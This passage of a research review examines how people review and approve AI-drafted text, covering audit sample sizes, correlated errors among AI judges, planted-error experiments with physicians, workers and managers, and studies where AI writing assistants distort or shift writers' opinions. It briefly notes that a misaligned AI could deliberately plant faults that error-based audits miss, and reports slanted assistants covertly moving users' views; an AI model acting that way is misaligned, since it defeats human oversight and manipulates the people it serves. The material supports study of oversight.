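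Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, built a model around this difference between what a worker loses and what an institution loses. Their worker decides whether to give a task to an AI system and, if so, how hard to check the result. In most versions of the model, a small change in the worker's abilities can abruptly change that decision. A worker who becomes slightly slower at doing the job unaided can switch from doing it themselves to approving the AI's work unchecked, while one who becomes slightly better at checking can switch to handing the job over and checking the result. A more capable AI system can lower the quality of what the institution gets, because workers who are poor at checking become more willing to hand over work that they would have done better themselves. This happens even when workers judge the AI correctly, and overestimating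 the AI makes it worse.

To show how real data could fit the model, Huang and colleagues used one clinician's records from a chest X-ray dataset. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases. The AI alone did so in 36.8%. With access to the AI's output, the clinician took about a third less time and matched the experts in 39.5% of cases, better than the AI but worse than working alone. In the model's terms, this clinician had about a 9% chance of noticing when the AI was wrong. That estimate rests on 38 cases and is only an illustration.

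A larger study also found that better AI can make results worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI recommendations of varying quality. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the trial, recruiters given the better AI were less accurate at judging applications than those given the worse one. Recruiters with the worse AI spent more time on each résumé and were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. Reviewers who adjusted their checking perfectly would have done no worse with better AI, so the result seems to reflect over-trust, low personal stakes or both.

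### How many clean drafts it takes

An organisation that wants to stop checking needs good evidence that its error rate is below the threshold, which it can get by auditing a random sample of drafts. If a share q of drafts is faulty, the chance that n audited drafts are all clean is (1 − q)^n. With q at the threshold of 0.85%, this falls to 5% when n reaches 352. So 352 audits, all clean, would justify stopping, with 95% confidence that the error rate is below the threshold. The number of audits needed is roughly 3 divided by the threshold.

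Even a good system will often fail this test. If its true error rate were 0.5%, comfortably below the threshold, it would have only about a 17% chance of producing 352 clean drafts in a row. The calculation also assumes that auditors find every fault. If they caught only 92%, like the 12-minute reviewer, the organisation would need about 385 clean audits. The result applies only to the kind of draft audited. Clean audits of drafts about gloves are little evidence that drafts about drug doses are safe, and the organisation would presumably have to restart the count for a new version of the AI system.

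One case in Lijo's experiment happened to include enough briefs to show that the drafting model's error rate was below the task's 4.5% threshold. The model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below 2.1% at 95% confidence if the briefs are independent. About 67 clean briefs would have been enough. The AI reviewer, which was not given this record, checked every line of 20 of the briefs and corrected nothing. Drafting and reviewing together cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the briefs alone.

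### Two reviewers

Many organisations ask a second person to approve anything important. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) sets out the usual argument for this. If two equally skilled reviewers work independently and each catches 70% of faulty drafts, then out of 100 faulty drafts the first catches 70 and the second catches 21 of the remaining 30. Together they catch 91, and nine go out.

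But if the second reviewer misses the same 30 drafts as the first, all 30 still go out. Real pairs are usually somewhere between these extremes. Suppose 20 of the 100 faulty drafts contain a wrong price that neither reviewer can check because neither has seen the supplier's quotation, and each reviewer catches 70 of the other 80, which is still 70% overall. Together they miss the 20 they can't check and about one more, so about 21 faulty drafts go out instead of 9. Adding a third reviewer who hasn't seen the quotation would still leave at least 20.

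A second reviewer may also have less reason to check. In the checking model, a first reviewer who spends 12 minutes on each draft leaves 0.85% of drafts faulty. Checking stops being worthwhile at exactly that rate, so a second reviewer who trusts the first and has the same costs should approve every draft without checking it.

Cymek measured how much effort people put in when they know someone else is doing the same job. Participants searched blurry images, made to resemble mammograms, for a rare letter E. In the first experiment, nobody saw a partner's marks, and second inspectors searched for about as long as people working alone. Solo inspectors found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than expected if partners missed targets independently. In the second experiment, second inspectors saw the marks of a supposedly reliable partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image,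 compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, but pairs still found many more targets than people working alone.

These results are encouraging, but the task suited double checking unusually well. Several participants found each target. People missed targets mostly because they were hurrying, and two people in a hurry tend to miss different things. A second approver who also lacks the quotation will miss the same thing as the first, however carefully both read.

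An experiment with AI reviewers shows how much the overlap matters. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by the model that had written the material caught 56 errors. A second review by the same model raised the total to 64, while a second review by another developer's model raised it to 85. The other developer's model caught 64 errors by itself, but 35 of these were among the original 56. If the two models had missed errors independently, they would have caught about 96 between them. Some of the gain may have come from the second model being a better reviewer, because two reviews by that model did nearly as well as the mixed pair.

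Large panels of AI models have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models judging the same items provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that choosing models from different families or changing the prompt didn't remove the shared errors. The problem may grow as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors.

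### Faults that looking won't find

For simplicity, the checking model assumes that a draft has at most one fault that matters, that reviewers never mistake something correct for a fault, and that repairs always work. It also assumes the exponential formula for detection. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) considered this formula fairly realistic for many military searches but a poor fit for others, and extended Koopman's method to any relationship between effort and detection. When Lijo tried other formulas, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, but over-trust never made the work slower or better.

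The assumption that anyone who looks long enough will find the fault is a more serious problem for approved text. A reviewer may have nothing to find if the fault is an omission, such as the missing latex in the glove report, or a slant made of correct statements.

For a reviewer who doesn't know what is missing, k is effectively infinite. Suppose that 20 of the 100 faulty drafts in the thousand omit something the reviewer doesn't know about. The best checking time is then about 11 minutes, and 28 faulty drafts go out instead of 8. Checking for longer would catch more of the 8 but none of the other 20. The reviewer's records wouldn't show that those 20 were faulty, and auditors with the same gap in their knowledge would miss them too.

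Song's results suggest that omissions are harder for AI reviewers as well. Across four reviewing set-ups, the reviewers caught 35% to 58% of factual errors but only 14% to 21% of missing functions. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is large.

The model also treats faults as accidents. Its formula suits something that stays where chance put it. Mathematicians use a different theory, called search games, when the hider chooses a place with the searcher in mind. Auditors similarly distinguish error from fraud. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) warns that auditors are more likely to miss a serious misstatement caused by fraud than one caused by error, and that procedures that work well for error may not work for fraud.

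The same caution applies to a misaligned AI system. A hospital could measure k and q carefully on honest mistakes, but neither number would necessarily hold for faults that the system chose to introduce. The hospital also could not rule out such faults with 352 clean audits.

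## Experiments: reviewers given documents with planted errors

In recent experiments with planted errors, miss rates among doctors, managers and paid online workers ranged from under a fifth to about three-quarters. People can approve a wrong number even with the draft and its source side by side on screen. Lijo's AI reviewer corrected every wrong figure it looked up.

### Doctors replying to patients

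Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, as they might in an ordinary inbox. Four of the drafts contained serious faults. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled a drug's name, another gave out-of-date advice about Covid-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

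*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a PcMED Project summary for clinicians, describes an experiment in which 20 physicians reviewed AI-written drafts, four of which contained planted errors. The average physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Each error got past at least 13 of the physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

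Between 35% and 45% of the 20 physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each fault, so at least four physicians must have edited each faulty draft and left the fault in. An organisation that treated edits as evidence of careful review would have counted them as careful reviewers.

The misspelled drug name seems to have been about as hard to catch as the missing warning about a clot. Only five of the 20 physicians caught the ketoacidosis error, and since the overall average was about 67%, the miss rates for the other three errors can't have been far above 65%. But 20 people are too few to rank types of error. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. A physician who noticed the typo but decided the patient would understand anyway may also have been counted as missing it.

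The experiment had no comparison group of physicians writing replies from scratch. A physician who missed ketoacidosis when an AI draft called it a stomach bug might also have missed it without the draft. The study therefore measured how many errors physicians missed in review, but not how many they missed because of the drafts.

### Numbers with the source alongside

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment on a narrower task. They showed 2,784 online workers in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the worker had to decide whether it was correct. (Scopes are standard categories of emissions; Scope 1, for example, covers a company's own operations.) The researchers, not an AI, wrote the statements,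 and they copied the kinds of error that language models had made on the same task in earlier work.

The first three tables were a warm-up, and the researchers scored only the other seven, four of which had a wrong figure. Workers caught 82% of misspellings and mixed-up digits, and about 77% of figures that came from the wrong cell of the table and so belonged to a different year or scope. But they caught only 31% of figures that broke a reporting rule, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company.

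All of these errors are substantive, even the mixed-up digits. Workers could find most of them by comparing two numbers, because the source was right below the statement. To catch a broken rule, though, they had to understand what the number stood for, and more than two-thirds of workers accepted the wrong figure even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

Workers also rejected figures that were right. Only 21% accepted a correct statement about BlackBerry. Recognising that it was correct took some knowledge of two different ways to calculate emissions from purchased electricity. In the previous section's checking model, reviewers never make this mistake. In practice, reviewers who don't understand the material will miss faults and also "correct" things that were fine.

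With four faulty tables and four types of error, each percentage probably reflects just one or two tables. The 31% could be due as much to one confusing table as to conceptual errors in general. The workers also weren't experts, and an accountant who specialises in emissions would presumably have done much better on both the broken rule and BlackBerry.

### Effort, rewards and first impressions

Beck and colleagues also randomly assigned half of the workers to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. The other half only had to say whether a figure was wrong. The workers who had to type corrections missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66%). In most approval processes, fixing a draft likewise takes more work than approving it with one click.

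Half of the workers could win a bonus of 75 pence for finishing in the top 10%, but the bonus made no meaningful difference. The checking model predicts that reviewers will look harder when they bear more of the loss from a missed fault, but a small chance of winning 75 pence is a weak test of that prediction. More effort also wouldn't have helped anyone who didn't understand the rule.

Another experiment used the warm-up tables, where the first three figures were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half. This had no effect on how many errors people caught later, which is surprising if reviewers adjust their checking to a system's record. One possible reason is that some workers missed the early errors and so didn't know the system had a bad record.

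Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more. Fewer than half of the workers had taken a survey about AI and automation a week before the task. Among them, those more favourable to AI missed more errors and were less accurate overall, though sceptics rejected more correct figures. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference.

### Does it matter who wrote the draft?

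Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. High miss rates suggest automation bias, but people also miss mistakes in other people's work. To test whether reviewers trust machines more than people, researchers can give them all the same faulty document and change only whether the named author is a person or a machine.

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary paper, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with managers in finance and human resources. They surveyed 1,261 managers and analysed the results of 813 who went on to do the experiment. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five budget documents or job descriptions containing planted errors. The instructions attributed the drafts to an AI tool, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex.

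Managers whose documents were labelled as an AI tool's work caught an average of 41% of the errors, and about 30% of the passages they flagged had nothing wrong with them. Managers given the other two labels caught almost exactly the same share of errors on average. The results are consistent with a difference of up to about four percentage points in either direction. However, about a quarter of the managers in the tool and human groups named the wrong author afterwards, and the label can't have had much effect on those who didn't take it in.

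The label did seem to matter for the 23% of managers who said their company already listed AI agents on its organisational charts. Among these managers, those reviewing an AI tool's work caught 37% of the errors, and those reviewing ALEX-3's work caught about 7 percentage points fewer. The ALEX-3 reviewers also assigned less of the responsibility for the documents to themselves and more to the AI system. Wiles and colleagues think that calling an AI system an employee makes its mistakes feel like somebody else's, even though nobody can discipline or sue an AI system.

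That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. If the 23% share held among the managers who handed in reviews, only about 55 managers from such companies saw each label. The labels also differed by more than the word "employee". Finance managers given the AI tool read that they had only recently started using it, while those given ALEX-3 read that it had been on their team for six months. Managers may have checked ALEX-3's work less because they were told it had been there longer.

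The managers also had little idea how well they had done. When another review was free, nearly all of them asked for one. The researchers then rewarded managers for requesting a second review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and penalized them for requesting one if they had caught more than half. Under the tool label, managers made the right choice only 58% of the time, not much better than guessing. An approver who sends only the doubtful drafts to a colleague would therefore often pick the wrong ones.

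Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether the direction of an error matters. They gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked right or wrong, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were right and the fair grade was 8, so the suggestion was too harsh. For the rest, only one answer was right and the fair grade was 2, so the suggestion was too lenient. The suggestion came from either "a colleague" or "an AI grading system", and the teachers then gave their own grade.

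This is a surface fault, because anyone who counts the correct answers can see that the grade doesn't fit. Even so, teachers who saw the harsh grade corrected only about half of its three-point error. Their own grades were 1.4 points away from the fair one on average when the harsh grade came from a colleague, and 1.6 points away when it came from an AI. In the paper's regression, the AI label made the remaining error 22% larger, while the plain averages differ by 14%. For lenient grades, the label made no significant difference.

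Teachers let an AI's harsh grades stand more often than a colleague's, even though they rated the AI grader well below the human one on qualities such as ability and fairness. According to the study's analysis, teachers who thought the AI was competent and responsible were the most likely to leave its harsh grades alone, and this accounts for over half of the effect. But the teachers gave these ratings after grading the exercise, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made. Each teacher also graded only one exercise, and the "fair" grade assumes that all five answers deserved equal marks.

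*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes another labelling experiment, in which doctors received the same incorrect advice labelled as coming from either an "AI system" or a "human expert". The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

Together, these experiments suggest that people tend to accept whatever is in front of them, and that most of the errors approvers miss have little to do with special trust in machines. That isn't very reassuring about AI agents that need human approval, because they can send an approver far more drafts than a colleague could.

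### Wrong advice that doctors could ignore

Reviewers might do better if they are trained or are free to ignore the AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which doctors had both advantages. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

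About 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors with sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. The first group's leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time, and the second group's was right 76.1% of the time. These averages appear to cover all six cases, only three of which had errors. If so, the effect on those three was probably about twice as large, which would mean a drop of nearly 30 percentage points in correct diagnoses.

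This is good evidence that wrong advice leads to worse decisions than right advice, even when people are free to ignore it. The trial had no group working without AI, so we can't tell whether the doctors would have done better without it. Some of the gap may come from good advice helping the first group. Sánchez points out that every doctor in the trial had the training, so nobody can tell whether it helped. It may have prevented an even larger drop.

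Experience gives partial protection. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Rating an image isn't the same as reviewing a document, but the radiologists usually went along with the wrong suggestions even though they had everything they needed to disagree.

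### Police reports without labels

To test whether approvers react differently to the way AI systems write, researchers have to vary the text and hide who wrote it. Labelling experiments can't test this because they keep the text the same.

Adams and colleagues asked 92 senior officers to assess 80 police reports from a randomised trial in which officers wrote some reports with an AI tool and some without. The reviewers were not told which were which. They held the rank of sergeant or above and had been responsible for approving reports for an average of 21.8 years. They produced 354 assessments in all.

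The reviewers couldn't tell the AI-assisted reports from the others any better than chance. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, but approved about 22% of each kind. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) quotes one of the researchers, the criminologist and former police officer Ian Adams, who considers the lower accuracy ratings the most important result.

These reviewers approved only 22% of the reports, so they were far from careless. But they rejected the kind they considered less accurate no more often than the rest.

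The tool works only from a transcript, so an AI-drafted report will lack anything that nobody said aloud unless the officer adds it. Reviewers rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete but approved them just as often. They seem to have sensed that something was missing without treating it as a reason to send the report back, whereas the usual worry is that approvers won't notice omissions.

The AI-assisted reports also used longer words and were harder to read, but the reviewers' ratings didn't reflect this. A sergeant can easily get through a dense report, but readers outside the police, who had no part in approving it, may have more trouble.

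Nobody planted errors in the reports, so the lower accuracy ratings are the reviewers' opinions, not a count of mistakes. The accuracy result has a p-value of 0.038, so a difference at least this large would appear about 4% of the time by chance alone. That is weak evidence because accuracy was one of six ratings tested. All six favoured the conventional reports, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time if the ratings were independent. They probably weren't, because a reviewer who dislikes a report is likely to mark it down on everything. The approval rates were equal, but if each kind of report received about half of the assessments, the true rates could still differ by eight or nine percentage points.

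### Which faults get through

The experiments with planted errors in documents produced these miss rates:

| Reviewers | Fault | What it took to catch it | Missed by or missed overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online workers | Misspelling or mixed-up digits | Comparing with a table on screen | 18% |
| Online workers | Figure from the wrong year or scope | Comparing with a table on screen | About 23% |
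| Online workers | Figure that breaks a reporting rule | Understanding a rule on screen | 69% |
| Physicians | Misspelled drug name | Reading closely | At least 65% |
| Physicians | Out-of-date vaccine advice | Current medical knowledge | At least 65% |
| Physicians | Unrecognised signs of a blood clot | Spotting what the reply left out | At least 65% |
| Physicians | Ketoacidosis dismissed as a stomach bug | Questioning the draft's diagnosis | 75% |
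| Managers | Various errors in budgets and job descriptions | Varied | 59% |

Most physicians missed a misspelled drug name, although surface faults should be the easiest to catch. Most online workers caught a wrong digit that they could find only by checking the source. The most likely explanation is that the two groups had different tasks. The workers had one number to check and knew where to check it. The physicians had to read a whole message while thinking about what the patient needed, with no hint that one word deserved attention. Someone approving text in an office is usually in a position closer to the physicians'.

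Reviewers in both groups often missed errors that take understanding to catch. Putting the source next to the draft helped the online workers with simple comparisons, but it helped much less with catching the broken rule.

Omissions are harder to study, but Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study that gives some idea of how they affect reviewers. Ten British breast-screening specialists examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their typical detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them, even though the prompts contained nothing false about those cancers.

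If documents work the same way, the hospital's tidy two-page report on surgical gloves could both leave out the latex and make a head of purchasing less likely to think of asking about it than if there were no report. This is a guess based on ten people looking at images. None of the document experiments compared reviewers of an incomplete draft with people who had no draft.

### Small samples and pretend stakes

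None of these percentages applies directly to a real office, because some of the samples are tiny and the larger experiments used short, artificial tasks. Faults were also far more common than in a decent AI system's output. Four of the physicians' 18 drafts were faulty, as were half of the recommendations for one group in the Pakistani trial.

Rarer faults would probably be harder to catch. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less watchful because most of the drafts were fine. If 14 good drafts out of 18 can have that effect, 99 out of 100 might have a stronger one. The checking model also supports this.

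Study participants may also be more careful than usual. The managers knew their task was to review documents, had an interface for flagging problems and had nothing else to do for 20 minutes, unlike someone approving drafts between meetings.

On the other hand, no patient could be harmed if a physician in the study sent a bad reply. A doctor with a real patient might open the medical record, remember the child's history or worry about being sued. None of these experiments had stakes close to that, and we can't infer from the 75-pence bonus how fear of harming a patient would affect reviewers. Real miss rates could therefore be higher or lower than the measured ones. The shortage of comparison groups is a separate problem that a larger sample wouldn't solve.

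Experimenters also have to choose faults they can score. A drug name is right or wrong, and a student has either four correct answers or one. None of the document experiments planted slanted wording. Scoring a missed slant would require agreement on which wording is neutral, and an approver who accepted the slanted version might simply agree with it.

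## Experiments: AI text that people endorse as their own

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, measured slant by comparing two versions of the same person's opinion. The person wrote one version, and an AI model wrote the other, which the person then edited and approved. Each reader saw one version, with no mention of AI, and described the writer. If readers consistently get a different impression from the AI version, something in the approved text is causing it. This comparison doesn't require anyone to decide which version is neutral.

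Across five studies, 2,939 writers and nearly 20,000 readers took part.

### Writers who preferred the AI's version

In the main study, 1,501 UK adults each gave their opinions on three political proposals, drawn at random from a pool of 100 on subjects such as healthcare, immigration and climate policy. For each proposal, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. An AI model then received the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph, and wrote its own paragraph expressing the participant's opinion. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o, which were current in June 2025 but are now well out of date.

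The researchers asked the writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Writers changed it only 23% of the time, and most changes were minor. The researchers then asked which paragraph they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone. Writers preferred the AI's in 63% of cases and their own in about 16%, and had no preference in the rest.

People in paid online studies want to finish, so some writers may have left the AI's text unedited because they were in a hurry. Haste can't explain why writers preferred the AI's paragraphs to their own, because they had already written their own and could have chosen them without extra work. In just over half of the cases where they preferred the AI's paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

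The same thing seems to happen outside politics. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of how researchers edit scientific abstracts, found that those who didn't know where an abstract came from saw AI-written ones as closer to ready for submission and planned to change them less. They were also more confident in their edits to the AI-written abstracts.

### How readers saw the writers

On average, ten readers rated each paragraph on 29 questions about the opinion, the writing and the writer. The main comparison left out the cases where writers preferred their own paragraph, since they would probably never have sent the AI's. All 29 impressions shifted. These are some of the changes, in points on a 100-point scale:

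| Readers' impression | Change with AI |
| --- | --- |
| The text is informative | +23.4 |
| The writer is optimistic | +9.6 |
| The text is clear | +9.5 |
| The text is relevant | +8.7 |
| The writer is confident | +7.8 |
| The writer's opinion is extreme | +4.5 |
| The writer is friendly | +4.5 |
| The writer is angry | −3.7 |
| The writer is open to changing their mind | −0.8 |

Readers also drew conclusions about the writers' backgrounds. When a writer had AI help, the odds that a reader placed them in a higher education bracket were 5.3 times as high. The odds were 4.4 times as high for a higher income bracket and 4.1 times as high for being taken for a native English speaker.

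Writers also began to seem more alike. Those whose own paragraphs made them seem least confident (the bottom tenth) gained about 18 points in perceived confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. Some of that gap is probably chance, since a paragraph that happened to get harsh readers would score higher the second time anyway. But the overall spread of the confidence ratings also shrank, which chance doesn't explain.

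Switching supplier wouldn't have avoided these shifts, because all three models moved readers' impressions in the same direction on nearly every measure and by almost the same amount, an average of 8.6 to 8.8 points across the 20 questions that used a 100-point scale. The shifts were smaller when the model had more to work with. They averaged 10.5 points when it was given only the writer's rating, 10.2 when it was given bullet points, and about 5 or 6 when it reworked a full paragraph. Since most people who use ChatGPT for writing give it existing text, the lower figures are probably the better guide to everyday use.

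In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked models to revise essays that people had written in 2021. The models changed the meaning significantly even when told to correct only the grammar. In a separate user study, heavy use of AI led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question. This is roughly the opposite of what Röttger and colleagues found, so we can't conclude that AI help generally makes opinions sound more extreme. One possible reason for the difference is that Röttger's writers had already committed to a position, which the model then expressed firmly, whereas someone who starts with a question may accept an answer that covers both sides.

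Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with the writers' own answers to the same questions, and found that AI-assisted paragraphs made those impressions less accurate. This counts against the argument that a fluent AI paragraph might give readers a truer picture of the writer than the writer's own attempt, since many people struggle to put their views into words.

The writers still welcomed some of the changes. They rated how okay they were with AI changing how they came across, on a scale where 50 is ambivalent. The average was 80.8 for seeming clearer and 72.5 for seeming more informative. The changes they liked best also tended to be the largest. But seeming more politically extreme scored only 35, and in general they didn't want AI to alter how their opinions, emotions or backgrounds came across, even though they had approved, and mostly preferred, paragraphs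 that made all of these changes.

### Checking a draft against your own opinion

The physicians who missed a misspelled drug name were reading for something else, and the online workers who accepted a wrong emissions figure didn't understand the rule it broke. Neither problem applied to Röttger's writers, who knew their own opinions better than anyone else did and had stated them minutes earlier. They could see the AI's whole paragraph, which was short, and had been told to change anything that didn't fit.

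Suppose a resident is mildly against a new cycle lane and asks a gated agent to turn two bullet points into a letter to the council. The draft is firm and well argued. The resident agrees with every sentence, likes the style and sends it. A councillor then counts the resident as a determined opponent. If a few hundred residents on both sides do the same, the council will think the town is bitterly divided when most of them have only a mild preference.

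The resident checked whether they agreed with the letter, but its effect depended on what a stranger would conclude about them, which is very hard to judge from your own letter. The 4.5-point shift is also too small to see in one text. It appears only across thousands of ratings, and no particular sentence contains it, so the resident could reread the letter many times and still agree with it.

This kind of problem is also less likely to be corrected later. The tenant who got the wrong notice period eventually found out, but the resident will probably never learn how the councillor read the letter.

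### Changing the model instead

Röttger and colleagues then tried to remove the shift towards extremity, which was clear and unwelcome. They recruited 769 new writers and gave the models only bullet points, because the effect had been strongest with that input. Without intervention, the AI's paragraphs made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme.

They first tried adding 113 words to the model's instructions, describing the effect, explaining that most writers disliked it and telling the model to preserve the writer's stance. The shift fell only to 6.2 points, a drop that could easily be chance.

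The other method chose among several drafts from the writing model. The researchers used ratings from the main study to train two models. One predicted what stance on the issue readers would see in an AI paragraph, and the other predicted what stance they would see in the paragraph the writer would have written from the same bullet points. The system picked the draft whose predicted stance was closest to the writer's, with a heavier penalty for erring towards the extreme. This cut the unwanted shift by 54.6%, to 3.4 points.

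With the intervention, writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9% without it. The gains they valued in perceived confidence and clarity also shrank by about 27% each, and the gain in perceived knowledge shrank by about 17%. Readers tend to form these impressions together, so a writer who seems less extreme also seems less sure and less clear.

This is a problem for any developer who treats approval as a measure of quality. A company that tested both versions and kept the one its users preferred would keep the one that distorted their opinions more. Röttger and colleagues think the distortions probably arose through training on human ratings, because raters may like text that sounds informed, confident and upbeat. If so, training on more approvals would make the distortions worse.

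After the correction, people still chose the AI's paragraph nearly half the time. An organisation that wanted to avoid misrepresenting its staff or customers could therefore accept the drop in preference, though a company competing for users has less reason to do so.

### Trust and persuasion

Two more studies tested whether the changed impressions affect what readers do and believe. In the first, 802 readers played four rounds of a trust game. In each round they received 20p and decided how much to give to the author of a paragraph. They understood that the author would get three times that amount and could send some of it back, so a larger gift meant more trust. Readers gave an average of 1.56p more to authors of AI-assisted paragraphs.

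In the second, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with political proposals before and after reading a paragraph about each. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points (on a 100-point scale) further towards the paragraph's position than human-written ones did.

Both effects grew with the amount of distortion. The researchers had picked the 200 pairs of paragraphs in which AI had changed readers' impressions the least and the 200 in which it had changed them the most. In the low-distortion pairs, AI-assisted authors received 0.58p more and their paragraphs were no more persuasive. In the high-distortion pairs, they received 2.49p more and their paragraphs moved readers 2.87 points further.

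Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the effects come from distortion rather than from AI assistance in general. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they sorted existing pairs by distortion instead of assigning it at random. AI had changed impressions most where the person's own paragraph was weak, and almost any competent rewrite of a weak paragraph would probably win more trust. Their measure of distortion also averaged all 20 scales, including clarity and informativeness, so a pair could count as highly distorted mainly because the AI's version was better written. The studies show that approved AI text gets more trust and changes more minds than the same people's own writing, but they don't show how much of that difference comes from slant.

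An extra 1.4 points is also a small effect on any one reader. It could add up, since Röttger and colleagues report that people now make tens of billions of requests for writing help a month. But in this experiment AI helped writers on both sides of every sort of issue, so across a whole debate much of the extra persuasion would cancel out. Opinions on both sides would sound firmer, but the average opinion would barely move. Less of the persuasion would cancel out if the model favoured one side.

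### When the writer's opinion moves too

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest used an editor that suggested text from the language model GPT-3 whenever they paused. The researchers had set the model to argue that social media is good for society when helping some of these writers, and that it is bad for society when helping the others.

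Writers with an assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for the position its suggestions supported. They typed 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, so they hadn't simply let the assistant write the post. Their opinions also shifted. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those given suggestions favourable to social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. Critical suggestions had an effect of similar size in the other direction.

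Few writers noticed that the model's suggestions were slanted. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the model said its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable. Among those who disagreed with it, 30% said so, and more than half called the suggestions balanced.

The experiment covered one topic and didn't record what people thought beforehand. Some of the same researchers addressed both problems in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026), a larger study with 2,582 participants across two experiments.

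In the first experiment, 1,485 participants wrote about standardised testing in education, some of them with AI suggestions that favoured it (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). On a five-point scale, those who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing unaided. The list had a weaker effect than the suggestions, so new information can't fully explain the shift.

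About 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. They chose to reject the suggestions, so they aren't a random group. In the earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the model accepted less of its text. If that was also true here, the people who accepted nothing probably began further from the AI's position than average, which makes their shift more striking.

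In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions and, weeks later, wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a biased assistant moved from their earlier opinion towards the AI's position, while those without one didn't. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

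The researchers measured opinions soon after the writing, so nobody knows whether the change lasts. They also can't say what causes it. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have just written, infer their opinion from it, or find the AI's arguments easier to recall.

An author checks a draft by comparing it with their own opinion. If reading the draft has already brought that opinion closer to the text, the two will seem to match. Röttger's writers partly avoided this because they had recorded their opinion and written a paragraph before the AI produced anything, but most people who use a writing assistant at work do neither.

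### From having ideas to judging them

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens while people write. They gave 19 people the same kind of biased assistant, then interviewed each of them while replaying their session, pausing at each suggestion to ask what they had been thinking.

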